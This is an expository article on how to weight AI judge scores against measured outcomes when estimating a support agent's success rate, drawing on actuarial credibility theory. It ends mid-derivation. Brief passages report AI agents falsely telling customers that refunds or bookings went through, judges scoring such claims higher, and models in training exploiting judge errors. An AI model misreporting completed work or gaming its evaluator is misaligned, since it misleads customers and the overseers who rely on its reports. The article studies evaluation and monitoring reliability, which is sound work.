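# How Fast Oversight Should Shift from AI Judges to Measured Outcomes

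## AI judges, measured outcomes and the weighting problem

An AI judge is a trained model, or a language model following written instructions, that scores another system's work without seeing how that work turned out. A measured outcome is a result observed after the work is done, either in the world or through a trusted check, such as a refund arriving or a repaired program passing its tests. A company that runs an AI system often has both kinds of evidence about it. Judge scores come immediately and cover every case, but they contain errors. Outcomes are closer to the truth, but they come late, cost money or never come. Anyone who wants a single estimate of how well the system works must decide how much weight to give each source, and how quickly to shift that weight towards outcomes as they accumulate.

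### What an AI judge does

In a typical case from customer support, *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) describes a judge that grades AI support agents on conversations from the contact-centre company Dialpad. The judge receives the agent's instructions, the company's policies, the conversation and a log of the software tools the agent called. It classifies the result as success, partial success, failure, a correct handoff or a correct recognition that the request was outside the agent's remit. It also reports whether the agent invented any actions, and rates five qualities, such as adherence to the workflow, from 1 to 5. A fixed rule converts these results into a pass or a fail. The judge receives only information from the conversation or earlier, so its verdict doesn't change if the customer calls back two days later with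 the same problem.

Developers use judges like this to choose between versions of a system. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, describes the usual routine for support agents: a language model plays the customer, a judge scores the transcripts, and the developers promote the version with the higher score.

Judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A program can check the answer to a maths problem. For open-ended work, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes, developers replace the checker with a language model that scores each answer against a list of criteria, and the choice of judge affects the trained model even when the criteria stay the same. (A model in training can also learn to exploit the judge's errors.)

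Once a system is live, a judge can monitor it by reading the record of each job and flagging failures. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this the standard approach. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) give the general reason for all these uses, which is that a judge is the most practical source of feedback where ground truth is sparse.

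AI judging is also very cheap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five 2026 language models compare two answers to a question, and paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand verdicts. Decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, cost between $0.02 and $0.20 per thousand. Support transcripts are longer, but Bodhwani and colleagues put the cost of simulating and judging one at a few cents, with no labelled data from real customers.

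### What counts as a measured outcome

Outcomes are cleanest when a program inspects the result. Bodhwani and colleagues used simulated airline and retail support tasks in which software checks whether the company's database ended up in the right state. Such a check is rarely available with live customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bank Nubank relies on a survey asking customers after a support contact whether they would recommend the service, and on the share of problems that customers resolve without reaching a human. Nubank first screens out weak versions of its agents with AI judges. It then gives each remaining version 1% of traffic, and later more, while live results come in. Gupta and colleagues call those live signals "slow, sparse", and each one exposes a real customer to the risk of a bad agent.

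The judges' assessments at Nubank were informative. Among the deployed versions of one agent, those in which the judges found fewer failures also had larger gains in the customer survey and in self-service. This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about the versions the judges had already rejected, and customer satisfaction is only indirect evidence that a problem was solved.

Bodhwani and colleagues tested how well satisfaction ratings indicate whether a customer's task was completed. Three people rated 150 simulated support conversations without knowing the results. The task had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a high rating carried essentially no information about success. The raters were reading other people's conversations, and a real customer who later finds the refund missing might answer differently.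 Still, treating satisfaction scores as ground truth about resolution can replace a biased AI judge with another biased measure.

Other metrics need similar care. The support system in *CARE* (2026) tracks how often the agent passes customers to human staff, but only as a secondary signal, because passing a customer on is sometimes the correct result. *CARE* also has a judge inspect conversations that ended correctly, since an agent can break a policy and still reach the right result.

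### Bias and noise

A judge's errors have two parts. Noise is the part that varies from score to score with no consistent direction. Bias is the judge's average error in one direction. If the true success rate is $p$, each judge score is

$$s_i = p + b + e_i,$$

where $b$ is the bias and $e_i$ is noise with an average of zero and variance $v$. Take the average of $m$ scores with independent noise and the result is $p + b$ plus a remainder with variance $v/m$. Four times as many scores cut the typical size of that remainder in half. They leave $b$ exactly where it was.

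Researchers can measure a judge's noise by asking it the same question more than once. When Lukassen and colleagues sent identical prompts twice, the five language models of 2026 changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on a set of real user questions. Older and smaller models did worse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two of them 50 times on each of 29 pairs of closely matched answers, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Part of that figure reflects sensitivity to order, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs. Repeating the question and taking a majority vote reduces noise, and eleven runs were enough, on average, for the vote to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

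But a judge's consistent verdict can still be wrong. Six of the eight decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on those user questions, so they had almost no noise. All eight were biased in at least three of twelve tests. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and asking the model again would mostly have produced the same wrong verdict.

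Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested averaging repeated votes from a small judge. On a deliberately tricky set of paired answers, its accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. Five votes still did worse than random guessing because the votes tended to be wrong on the same items.

Adding different judges to the panel helps more. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of an average benchmark score into components. The components due to the choice of questions and to random variation in the answers shrink as questions and answers are added, but the component due to the judge shrinks only as judges are added. Adding judges does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares, however. Bodhwani and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared 87 pairs of agents with nearly equal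 success rates. Their best single judge favoured the worse agent in 27 pairs, and the average of four judges also got 27 wrong. For the same reason, high agreement between a cheap judge and a stronger one, which Laskar and colleagues measured, cannot rule out an error common to both.

Researchers have found many things that can bias a judge's verdict, including the order of the answers, their length, their emotional tone, a fake citation, a claim that most people prefer one answer, or the name of a famous model attached to it. Judges also tend to favour models from their own family. In the Amazon study, a Claude judge was about 0.75 points too generous to Claude agents on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT judge scoring the same agents. These biases change as models do. Lukassen and colleagues found that answer order, which heavily swayed the judges of 2024, hardly affects the language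 models of 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored padded answers higher, but all five newer models score a good answer lower if it is padded.

For a support agent, the most worrying bias is that AI judges give higher scores when the agent confidently says it has completed the task. Advani studied agents that told customers a refund or a booking change had gone through when the database showed no such change. Judges scored conversations containing such claims 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the claims were true. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less prone to this bias. The bias inflates the estimated success rate, and judging more transcripts from the same agent will not correct it.

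### A support agent with a lenient judge

Suppose a company runs an AI support agent and has an AI judge score every conversation. The company predicts from these scores that the agent solves 80% of customers' problems. The true rate is 65%, so the judge bias is $b = 0.15$. The company does not know the true rate or the bias, because it learns the outcome for only some cases, through follow-up checks.

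Low coverage is realistic. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), only 537 of 8,880 support conversations, about 6%, ended with a customer rating. Customers who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Average satisfaction was 3.62 in the survey, but 2.91 when a model estimated it for every conversation. Some of that gap could be the model's error. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that the company's known outcomes are a random sample.

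The company can blend its two sources:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{observed success rate} + (1 - Z) \times 0.80.$$

The weight $Z$ runs from 0, which means trusting the judge alone, to 1, which means trusting outcomes alone. A single outcome is either a success or a failure, so its variance around the true rate is $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$, and the average of $n$ outcomes has variance $0.2275/n$. The typical error of the blend (the square root of its average squared error) is then

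$$\sqrt{Z^2 \times \frac{0.2275}{n} + (1 - Z)^2 \times 0.15^2}.$$

| Known outcomes | Judge only (Z = 0) | Outcomes only (Z = 1) | Equal mix (Z = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.150 | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.048 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.015 | 0.075 |

If the company relies on the judge alone, its error never shrinks. Out of 10,000 conversations a month, it believes that 2,000 customers left with their problem unsolved, when the actual number is 3,500. The error can also lead the company to choose the worse agent. A replacement agent that solves 72% of problems, but closes its conversations more modestly and so gets 0.78 from the judge, would lose to the current agent, which solves 65% and gets 0.80.

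Estimates based on outcomes alone are unreliable at first. After three outcomes there is a 27% chance that all three were successes, in which case the company concludes that its agent never fails. It takes about ten outcomes for the typical error to become as small as the judge's. The agent as a whole has more than enough, since at 6% coverage 10,000 conversations yield about 600 outcomes. But a new version that gets 1% of the traffic has only six. Outcomes are also scarcer when the company wants a separate figure for billing questions or for one group of customers.

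With ten outcomes, the equal mix beats both the judge alone and outcomes alone. Past about 30, it does worse than outcomes alone, because half of the judge's bias stays in the estimate however many outcomes arrive. No constant weight is right for every number of outcomes in this example, and the dispute is about what should make the weight change.

### Five answers, and the facts they depend on

1. Let the evidence set the pace. Credibility theory, a method from insurance that *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025) traces to Hans Bühlmann's work of 1967, would set the weight at $Z = n/(n + K)$, where $K$ depends on how noisy outcomes are and how unreliable the judge is.
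2. Fix a schedule in advance, for example by halving the judge's weight every month, whatever the outcomes show in the meantime.
3. Keep the judge scoring every case, and use the cases with known outcomes to estimate its error and subtract it.
4. Follow outcomes as soon as there are any, and drop the judge from the estimate.
5. Keep judgement in charge, and treat outcomes as advice to the judge or to the people who write its criteria, on the ground that outcomes can miss things that matter.

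Much of the disagreement between these positions is factual, starting with whether a company can estimate its judge's reliability at all. A company can measure the gap of 0.15 only from cases that have both a score and an outcome, and with ten such cases the estimate's typical error is also 0.15.

The judge's errors may also change over time. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that unchanged judges accepted failed work from stronger coding agents more often than from weaker ones, so a correction that a company learned on last year's agent may not fit this year's.

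It also matters whether outcomes are rare, or whether the company sees them only for selected cases. If it follows up only the conversations that the judge passed, it will never learn which of the rejected ones solved the customer's problem.

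## Let the evidence set the pace: credibility weighting

Credibility theory is the branch of insurance mathematics used to decide how much an insurer should rely on a client's own claims record when that record is short. American actuaries developed it in the 1910s to set rates for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work. An insurer setting a rate for a machine shop could use the shop's own accident record and the average for all machine shops. A shop with twelve workers can go years without an accident by luck, so its record is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The record of a manufacturer with thousands of workers may be a better guide than the trade average.

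A company with an AI judge has much the same problem. Its measured outcomes correspond to the shop's own accidents, and the judge's prediction corresponds to the trade average. Actuaries solved the problem by giving the shop's own record more weight as it grows, at a pace that depends on how unreliable the trade average is.

### How insurers arrived at the rule

In *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure is Necessary* (1914), the actuary Albert Mowbray asked how many workers an insurer must observe before it can rely on their accident rate. He called a pure premium (the part of the price that covers expected claims) dependable if it is very likely to be within a chosen distance of the true value. In his examples, he required a 90% chance of being within 10%. To meet that standard, an insurer had to observe 4,605 workers for temporary disability, which affected about one worker in 18 in his figures,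 and 448,264 for fatal accidents, which affected about one in 1,700.

Actuaries now call this approach limited-fluctuation credibility. In a common version, the observed number of claims must have a 90% chance of falling within 5% of the expected number. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, an open textbook chapter, derives the threshold for claims that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, and 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The expected number of claims must therefore be at least

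$$\left(\frac{1.645}{0.05}\right)^2 = 1{,}082,$$

the figure that BattleActs, a study site for actuarial exams, gives for this standard. With 1,082 claims or more, the client's record gets full credibility, $Z = 1$, and the insurer ignores the average for the trade. With fewer, the weight is

$$Z = \sqrt{\frac{n}{1{,}082}},$$

so about 270 claims earn a weight of one half.

Below the threshold $n_0$, the square root keeps the random variation in the blended estimate equal to that of a record just large enough to be fully credible. If the client's average over $n$ observations has variance $\sigma^2/n$, it contributes variance $Z^2\sigma^2/n$ to the blend. Since $Z^2 = n/n_0$, that contribution is $\sigma^2/n_0$, whatever the value of $n$.

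For the support agent with a true success rate of 65%, the same standard requires 583 outcomes. This differs from 1,082 because the company is estimating a success rate, not a Poisson count. A new version that yields six outcomes a month would need eight years to reach 583. After ten outcomes, the square-root rule puts 13% of the weight on outcomes and 87% on the judge. These weights are the same whether the judge is wrong by 15 percentage points or by one, because the derivation treats the judge's estimate as a fixed number with negligible variance and doesn't account for how far it is from the truth. The standard is also arbitrary. If the company accepts an estimate within 10% of the true rate instead of 5%, the threshold drops from 583 to 146.

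Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), brought the quality of the second estimate into the weight. If all machine shops are about equally dangerous, a shop with an unusual record has probably just been lucky or unlucky. If they differ widely, the unusual record probably reflects a real difference. Whitney also noted that an unreliable trade average deserves less weight. Using what statisticians then called inverse probability and now call Bayesian reasoning, he derived a weight that simplifies to

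$$Z = \frac{n}{n + P(1-P)/\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $P$ is the accident probability for the trade, $n$ is the number of workers observed at the shop, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the true accident probability across shops. The quantity $P(1-P)$ is the variance due to chance in a single yes-or-no event. The formula therefore already compares the noise in the client's record with the spread of clients around the average.

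Whitney's committee had no practical way to measure $\varepsilon^2$ for every trade. Its chairman, W. W. Greene, suggested replacing the term with a constant, $K$, and the committee used $Z = Pn/(Pn + K)$, where $Pn$ is the expected number of accidents. Whitney wrote, "In practice K must be determined by judgment."

American insurers used both the square-root rule and the $n/(n+K)$ rule for decades. Hans Bühlmann came across this practice as a young actuary. Before a stay in the United States in the 1960s, the reinsurer Swiss Re asked him to find out whether mathematics was of any use outside life insurance, according to *Zeitreise* (2023), a history by the Swiss actuaries' association (SAV). In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), Bühlmann reported that the American formula did "an excellent job" and gave a proof of the formula in about two pages.

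Bühlmann treated each client's true average claim as a random draw from a population of clients. He then looked for the straight-line formula, a constant plus $Z$ times the client's observed average, with the smallest expected squared error. The constant turns out to be $1-Z$ times the population average, and the remaining task is to choose $Z$ so as to minimise

$$Z^2\,\frac{E[\sigma^2]}{n} + (1-Z)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\mu].$$

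The solution is $Z = n/(n+K)$ with $K = E[\sigma^2]/\mathrm{Var}[\mu]$, where $E[\sigma^2]$ is the average chance variance of a single observation and $\mathrm{Var}[\mu]$ is the variance of the true averages across clients. Whitney had assumed that true hazards follow a normal curve, but Bühlmann's proof needs no assumption about the shape of any distribution, so it covers the size of claims as well as their number.

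The older limited-fluctuation rule caps the random movement in the estimate, while Bühlmann's least-squares rule minimises the total error, including the error from relying on an average that doesn't fit the client. Bühlmann's rule also has no threshold for full credibility, because $Z$ approaches 1 as the record grows but never reaches it.

In 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the model to records of uneven size. An exercise in OpenActTexts applies the extension to a business that insures 9 vehicles in the first year, 12 in the second and 15 in the third, and makes 5, 4 and 4 claims. Across all such businesses the true claim rate averages 0.5 per vehicle per year, with a variance of 0.05. The claims follow a Poisson distribution, so the average chance variance for one vehicle in one year is also 0.5, and $K = 0.5/0.05 = 10$. The weight depends on the total of 36 vehicle-years, so $Z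 = 36/(36 + 10)$, or 0.78. The business's own rate is 13 claims in 36 vehicle-years, or 0.36, and blending it with the general average gives 0.39. For 18 vehicles in the fourth year, the insurer should expect seven claims, compared with nine if it used the general average alone.

A company can pool its outcomes in the same way. If one month has 600 outcomes and another has six, the company can calculate a single success rate from all 606 instead of averaging the two monthly rates as though they were equally informative.

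Insurers still use the Bühlmann–Straub model. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026) sorts sectors of the economy into risk groups for group life insurance, where between 0.01% and 1% of workers die in a year. Sorting by raw death rates puts a small sector with no deaths in the safest group, and a single death can later move it to the most dangerous. The groups were more stable over time when each sector's record was first weighted with the model. Raw success rates have the same problem when a new version of an AI agent happens to solve its first three tasks.

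### A judge in place of the trade average

No published study appears to have used credibility theory to weigh an AI judge against measured outcomes, so what follows applies the actuarial result to a new case. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the theory to the accident records of driverless cars, which are measured outcomes of an AI system, but it involves no AI judge. Each city's record gets a weight that grows with the number of incidents there, and the rest of the weight goes to the average across cities. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* builds credibility weighting into a neural network that predicts insurance claims. Research on AI judges has used other statistical methods. *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits Bayesian regression models to estimate how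 scores depend on properties of the grader, such as whether it is a person or a model.

A trade average comes from the measured claims of all the clients, so it is too high for some and too low for others, and these errors cancel out across the clients. A judge's errors may not cancel out, because it can score every group of tasks too high at once. The derivation therefore needs a bias term that Bühlmann's doesn't have.

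Take one group of tasks, such as the billing questions that the support agent handles, and let $p$ be the true success rate in that group. The judge's prediction is

$$J = p + b + u.$$

The bias $b$ is the judge's average error over all groups. The term $u$ is the amount by which its error in this group departs from that average. It averages zero across groups, and its variance is the judge spread $\tau^2$. The company has so many judge scores that the noise in their average is negligible. The average of the $n$ measured outcomes is

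$$\bar{X} = p + e,$$

where $e$ is chance error with an average of zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$.

If the company gives the judge a weight $w$ and outcomes the remaining $1-w$, the error of the blended estimate is

$$w(b+u) + (1-w)e.$$

The next step is to square this and take the average. The cross terms disappear because $u$ and $e$ both average zero and are unrelated to each other. What remains is the mean squared error:

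$$\text{MSE}(w) = w^2(b^2+\tau^2) + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The first term grows as the company relies more on the judge, and the second grows as it relies more on a small number of outcomes. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which is where

$$w(b^2+\tau^2) = (1-w)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{b^2+\tau^2+\sigma^2/n} = \frac{K}{n+K}, \qquad K = \frac{\sigma^2}{b^2+\tau^2}.$$

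The credibility weight on outcomes is therefore

$$Z = 1-w = \frac{n}{n+K}.$$

The judge's bias enters the estimate multiplied by the judge's weight, so the residual bias is

$$wb = \frac{bK}{n+K}.$$

Putting the best $w$ back into the mean squared error reduces it to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n+K}.$$

An average of $n+K$ outcomes, without a judge, would have the same error. A judge with $K = 10$ is therefore worth ten measured outcomes, and the company gets that benefit once, at the start.

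The formula includes $b^2$ because the company doesn't know the bias. If it did, it could subtract $b$ from every prediction, leaving only the spread. A judge with a bias of 0.12 and a spread of $\tau = 0.09$ has a typical error of 0.15, since $0.12^2 + 0.09^2 = 0.15^2$. For the support agent, this judge is worth about ten outcomes, but it would be worth 28 with the bias removed.

### How fast the weight moves

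For the lenient judge, whose error is all bias, $K = 0.2275/0.15^2$, or about 10. A better judge, wrong by 0.05, gives $K = 0.2275/0.0025 = 91$. Because $K$ depends on the square of the judge's error, a judge with one-third the error is worth nine times as many outcomes. The outcome variance matters much less, because it stays between 0.21 and 0.25 for any success rate between 30% and 70%.

| Judge bias | Known outcomes | Weight on outcomes (Z) | Residual bias | Typical error |
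|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (K ≈ 10) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| 0.15 (K ≈ 10) | 100 | 0.91 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| 0.15 (K ≈ 10) | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.0015 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 (K = 91) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 0.05 (K = 91) | 100 | 0.52 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| 0.05 (K = 91) | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.004 | 0.014 |

At 100 outcomes, the better judge leaves more bias in the estimate than the worse one does, 0.024 against 0.014, because the better judge still has nearly half the weight while the worse one has 9%. The total error is still smaller with the better judge, because the estimate depends less on chance variation among the 100 conversations. A company that tried to eliminate residual bias as fast as possible would end up with a less accurate estimate.

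Once $n$ is much larger than $K$, the judge's weight is close to $K/n$. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) points out that the approach to full credibility therefore follows a power law. Ten times as many outcomes cut the residual bias to about a tenth, but chance error only to about a third. However biased the judge is, the residual bias eventually becomes small compared with the noise in the outcomes. With the lenient judge and 1,000 outcomes, residual bias is 0.0015 and the typical error is ten times that.

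The formula does not include time. Outcomes reach a weight of 0.9 when $n = 9K$, which for the lenient judge is 91 outcomes. At 600 outcomes a month, the support agent reaches that number in about five days, while a new version with six a month needs 15 months. If the follow-up checks stop, the weights stay where they are. For a company with many versions, products and customer groups, the main attraction of this approach is that one rule sets a different pace for each.

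The rule also helps the company choose between two agents, but chance still dominates when there are few outcomes. On the judge's scores alone, the company would always keep its current agent over the better replacement, which solves 72% of problems. If it uses $K = 10$ for both, the blended estimate puts the replacement ahead on average after only three outcomes each. With ten outcomes each, the company would still pick the better agent only slightly more than half the time, because ten conversations are too few to show the difference reliably under any weighting. With 100 each, it would pick the better agent about 84% of the time.

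The judge's contribution also shrinks quickly as outcomes accumulate if the judge is poor. The typical error of the blend equals that of outcomes alone multiplied by $\sqrt{Z}$. With the lenient judge, blending cuts the error by 30% at ten outcomes, 5% at 100, and 0.5% at 1,000. A company with plenty of outcomes and a judge like this one could stop blending and lose almost no accuracy. Credibility weighting is useful mainly for new versions and small groups of customers, or when the judge is good.

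### The judge as a prior belief

Bayesian updating gives the same weights. It starts with a prior belief, expressed as a probability distribution, and revises it as evidence comes in. For a success rate, the convenient prior is a beta distribution, which behaves like a tally of imaginary successes and failures. If a judge predicts 80% and its prediction counts as much as ten measured outcomes, the tally starts at eight successes and two failures. If the agent then solves six of its first ten real problems, the combined tally is 14 successes in 20, so the estimate is 70%. The credibility formula also gives 70%, because it weights the observed 60% and the predicted 80% equally.

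Each imaginary success or failure is a pseudo-observation, and the judge's prediction counts as much as $K$ of them. The open textbook chapter *Credibility*, from NonLifeMaths, shows that the Bayesian estimate for yes-or-no events with a beta prior is exactly a credibility formula. OpenActTexts shows the same for Poisson claims with a gamma prior.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of model to AI. It estimates a language model's reliability in each subdomain of a field. A "prior strength" parameter, which has the same role as $K$, determines how strongly each estimate leans towards the field's average. The second source of evidence is again an average of measured results rather than a judge's opinion.

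For other distributions, the credibility formula is only the best straight-line approximation to the Bayesian answer, and it can be inaccurate when the evidence is surprising. NonLifeMaths describes a portfolio in which half the drivers average 0.05 claims a year and the other half 0.15. Bühlmann's formula gives $K = 40$ for this portfolio. After a year with one claim, the Bayesian estimate of a driver's claim rate is 0.123 and the credibility estimate is 0.122. After a year with three claims, the Bayesian estimate is 0.146, but the credibility estimate is 0.171, higher than any driver's true rate.

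Suppose a company believes that its judge is typically wrong by 0.05 and so uses $K = 91$. The judge predicts 80%, and then only 50 of 100 outcomes are successes. A judge that accurate would almost never miss by so much, and chance doesn't explain the gap either, so the judge is evidently worse than the company thought. But $Z$ depends only on the number of outcomes and not on what they show, so the judge still gets 48% of the weight and the estimate is 64%. A Bayesian model that treats $K$ as uncertain, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* treats its prior strength, can shift weight away from the judge when such a gap appears. A company that uses the simple formula has to check for these gaps itself.

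### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation treats $K$ as known. Half a century after Whitney, Bühlmann remarked that the problem of estimating its two components from data "has not yet been attacked". Actuaries have since developed estimators, but according to OpenActTexts they still sometimes choose $K$ by judgement, using a smaller value when they want a responsive estimate and a larger one when they want a stable estimate.

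Setting $K$ too high is riskier than setting it too low. The mean squared error is a parabola in the judge's weight $w$, so the blend beats outcomes alone as long as $w$ is less than twice the best weight. A company that underestimates its judge stays below that limit and only wastes some information, but one that overestimates its judge can exceed it and do worse than with outcomes alone. If the judge's real error is 0.15 and the company believes it is 0.05, then at 100 outcomes the blend has a typical error of 0.076, compared with 0.048 for outcomes alone. A company that is unsure how good its judge is should therefore lean towards a smaller $K$.

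Reusing a $K$ from an earlier agent is also risky. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so a company cannot in general carry them over from one agent to another. Even within one business, a single $K$ may not suit every group. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026), a study of commercial insurance, found a better fit with a weight that rises more gradually with account size than any single $K$ allows.

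The rule also assumes a stable success rate, so an outcome from last year counts as much as one from yesterday. That makes no sense if the company has rewritten the agent's instructions in between. Bühlmann assumed that each client's risk stays constant from year to year, but he called for research on both trends and random changes. Mowbray had already warned that even a dependable rate holds only while conditions stay the same, and he gave the example of workers becoming more inclined to claim. The simplest remedy for a company is to count only outcomes from the current version of its agent, which makes $n$ smaller and gives the judge more weight again.

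The known outcomes must also be a random sample of all cases. Otherwise, as $n$ grows, $\bar{X}$ converges to the wrong value and the formula shifts all the weight to $\bar{X}$.

Finally, the variance $\sigma^2/n$ is correct only if the errors in the outcomes are independent. When a payment system fails for an afternoon, 50 refund requests can fail for one reason, and they carry far less information than 50 unrelated failures. Bühlmann noted that the proof still holds if the insurer replaces $\sigma^2/n$ with the actual variance of the average. Suppose shared causes move all of a month's outcomes up or down together by a typical 0.05. More outcomes from the same month don't reduce that error. If the judge is also typically wrong by 0.05, the best weight on that month's outcomes can't exceed one half, however many there are.

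The judge's error must also be unrelated to the chance error in the outcomes. The two errors become related if engineers adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched the same outcomes that the company now blends with those scores. The judge's scores then include some of the chance error in that sample, so the two sources agree more closely than they should. The company can avoid this by tuning the judge on one set of outcomes and using another for the blend.

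## Fix the schedule in advance, and why judge bias can persist

Credibility weighting requires an estimate of how wrong the judge usually is, and a company with few measured outcomes can make only a rough one. A fixed decay schedule, such as halving the judge's weight every month, appears to avoid this problem because the company sets the pace at the start.

How well a fixed schedule works depends on how the company applies the judge's weight. If it stores judge scores and outcomes separately and blends them whenever it needs an estimate, the judge's bias disappears on schedule, though often before there are enough outcomes to replace the judge. If it adds judge scores and outcomes to the same running data, early scores stay in the data, and the bias can last long after new scores stop receiving any weight.

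### Common schedules

Let $w_t$ be the judge's weight in round $t$, where a round is one conversation, and let $w_0$ be its starting weight. Four shapes are common:

- Constant: $w_t = w_0$.
- Linear: $w_t = w_0 \max(1 - t/N,\ 0)$. The weight falls by the same amount each round and reaches zero at round $N$.
- Exponential: $w_t = w_0 e^{-rt}$. The weight falls by the same fraction each round. With $r = 0.01$ it halves every 69 rounds.
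- Harmonic: $w_t = w_0\, h/(t+h)$. The weight is down to a half after $h$ rounds and a tenth after $9h$, so it has a long tail.

Machine-learning researchers use such schedules to withdraw help from a model during training. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used linear, exponential and S-shaped curves to reduce how often a model was given the correct previous word instead of its own guess. *ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) trains AI agents with guidance from a teacher model and linearly lowers the weight of that guidance to a minimum above zero.

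### The case for deciding in advance

Weights estimated from only a few outcomes can be badly wrong. If the support agent's first three outcomes are all successes, a company that estimates the outcome variance from them gets zero. $K$ is then also zero, and the credibility formula puts the success rate at 100%. A schedule that still gave the judge 90% of the weight would put it at 82%, which is also too high but much closer to the true 65%.

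Economists face a similar problem when they combine forecasts. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), a simple average of several forecasts often beats a combination whose weights are estimated from the forecasters' past errors, and the usual explanation is that estimating the weights adds error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) describes the clearest case, in which equal weights are best and estimating them can only add noise.

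A roughly correct weight also adds little error. With ten outcomes and the lenient judge, using a judge weight of 0.3 or 0.7 instead of the best value, 0.5, raises the typical error only from 0.106 to about 0.115. The analogy with forecasting is limited, though, because the explanation in *Forecast combinations* requires the gain from ideal weights to be small. The ideal weight for a judge falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as outcomes accumulate, so a weight that is about right in March can be far off by June.

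A schedule has other attractions. Anyone can check whether the company followed it, and a team can't choose the weights that make its own agent look good. It also comes with a guarantee, which Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, call a safety mechanism: the weight goes to zero however bad the judge is. (A constant weight has no such guarantee, of course.)

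In training, fading out a helper signal often works better than keeping it. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) trained agents with simulated bodies to compete in a three-dimensional world. Random movement almost never wins, so the agents at first also earned a reward for useful movement. That reward faded to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training, after which only the contest result counted. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026), a constant weight on a teacher's guidance did well early and then levelled off. The best of four schedules reduced the weight to zero by step 200 of about 300 and outperformed one that reached zero only at the end.

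The exact decay curve may not matter much. *AlphaSAGE* (2025) searches for formulas that predict stock returns, and it also rewards formulas for being novel and well structured. The resulting portfolio returned 3.3% a year when the weights on those extra rewards stayed constant, and 7.6% when they decayed, whether linearly or exponentially.

None of these helper signals was an AI judge, and all of them were used to get a model started. A company that wants to know its agent's success rate has a different problem, because it needs enough measured outcomes to rely on once it removes the helper signal.

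### Blending at read-out

Suppose the company stores the judge's prediction and the average outcome separately and blends them only when it needs an estimate, with weights $w_t$ and $1 - w_t$. The residual bias is $w_t b$. Halving $w_t$ halves this bias, including the part that came from old scores, because the new weight applies to every score.

The schedule doesn't depend on how many outcomes the company has. Suppose the judge's weight starts at 1 and decays exponentially at 0.01 a round, and the company's follow-up checks reach 1% of conversations. By round 1,000 the judge's weight is 0.00005 and its bias has gone, but the company has only ten outcomes. Their average has a standard error of 0.15, as large as the bias the schedule removed. The credibility blend would have an error of about 0.11 with the same data. The schedule does even worse at round 300, when the company has three outcomes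 and gives them 95% of the weight. The typical error is then 0.26, compared with 0.15 for the judge alone.

The same schedule is too slow if the company learns the outcome of every conversation. By round 100 the company has 100 outcomes, which alone would give an error of 0.048. But the schedule still gives the judge 37% of the weight, which raises the error to 0.063.

Halving the judge's weight every month has the same weakness. A new version of the support agent might have six outcomes a month, while the agent as a whole has 600. After one month, the judge has half the weight in both estimates. This is almost ideal for the new version, where the error is 0.123, compared with 0.119 for the credibility blend. For the agent as a whole, the error is 0.076, four times the error from using outcomes alone.

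If outcomes arrive at a steady rate, however, one schedule reproduces the credibility rule exactly. Let $q$ be the share of rounds with a known outcome, so that $n = qt$ after $t$ rounds. The judge's credibility weight is then

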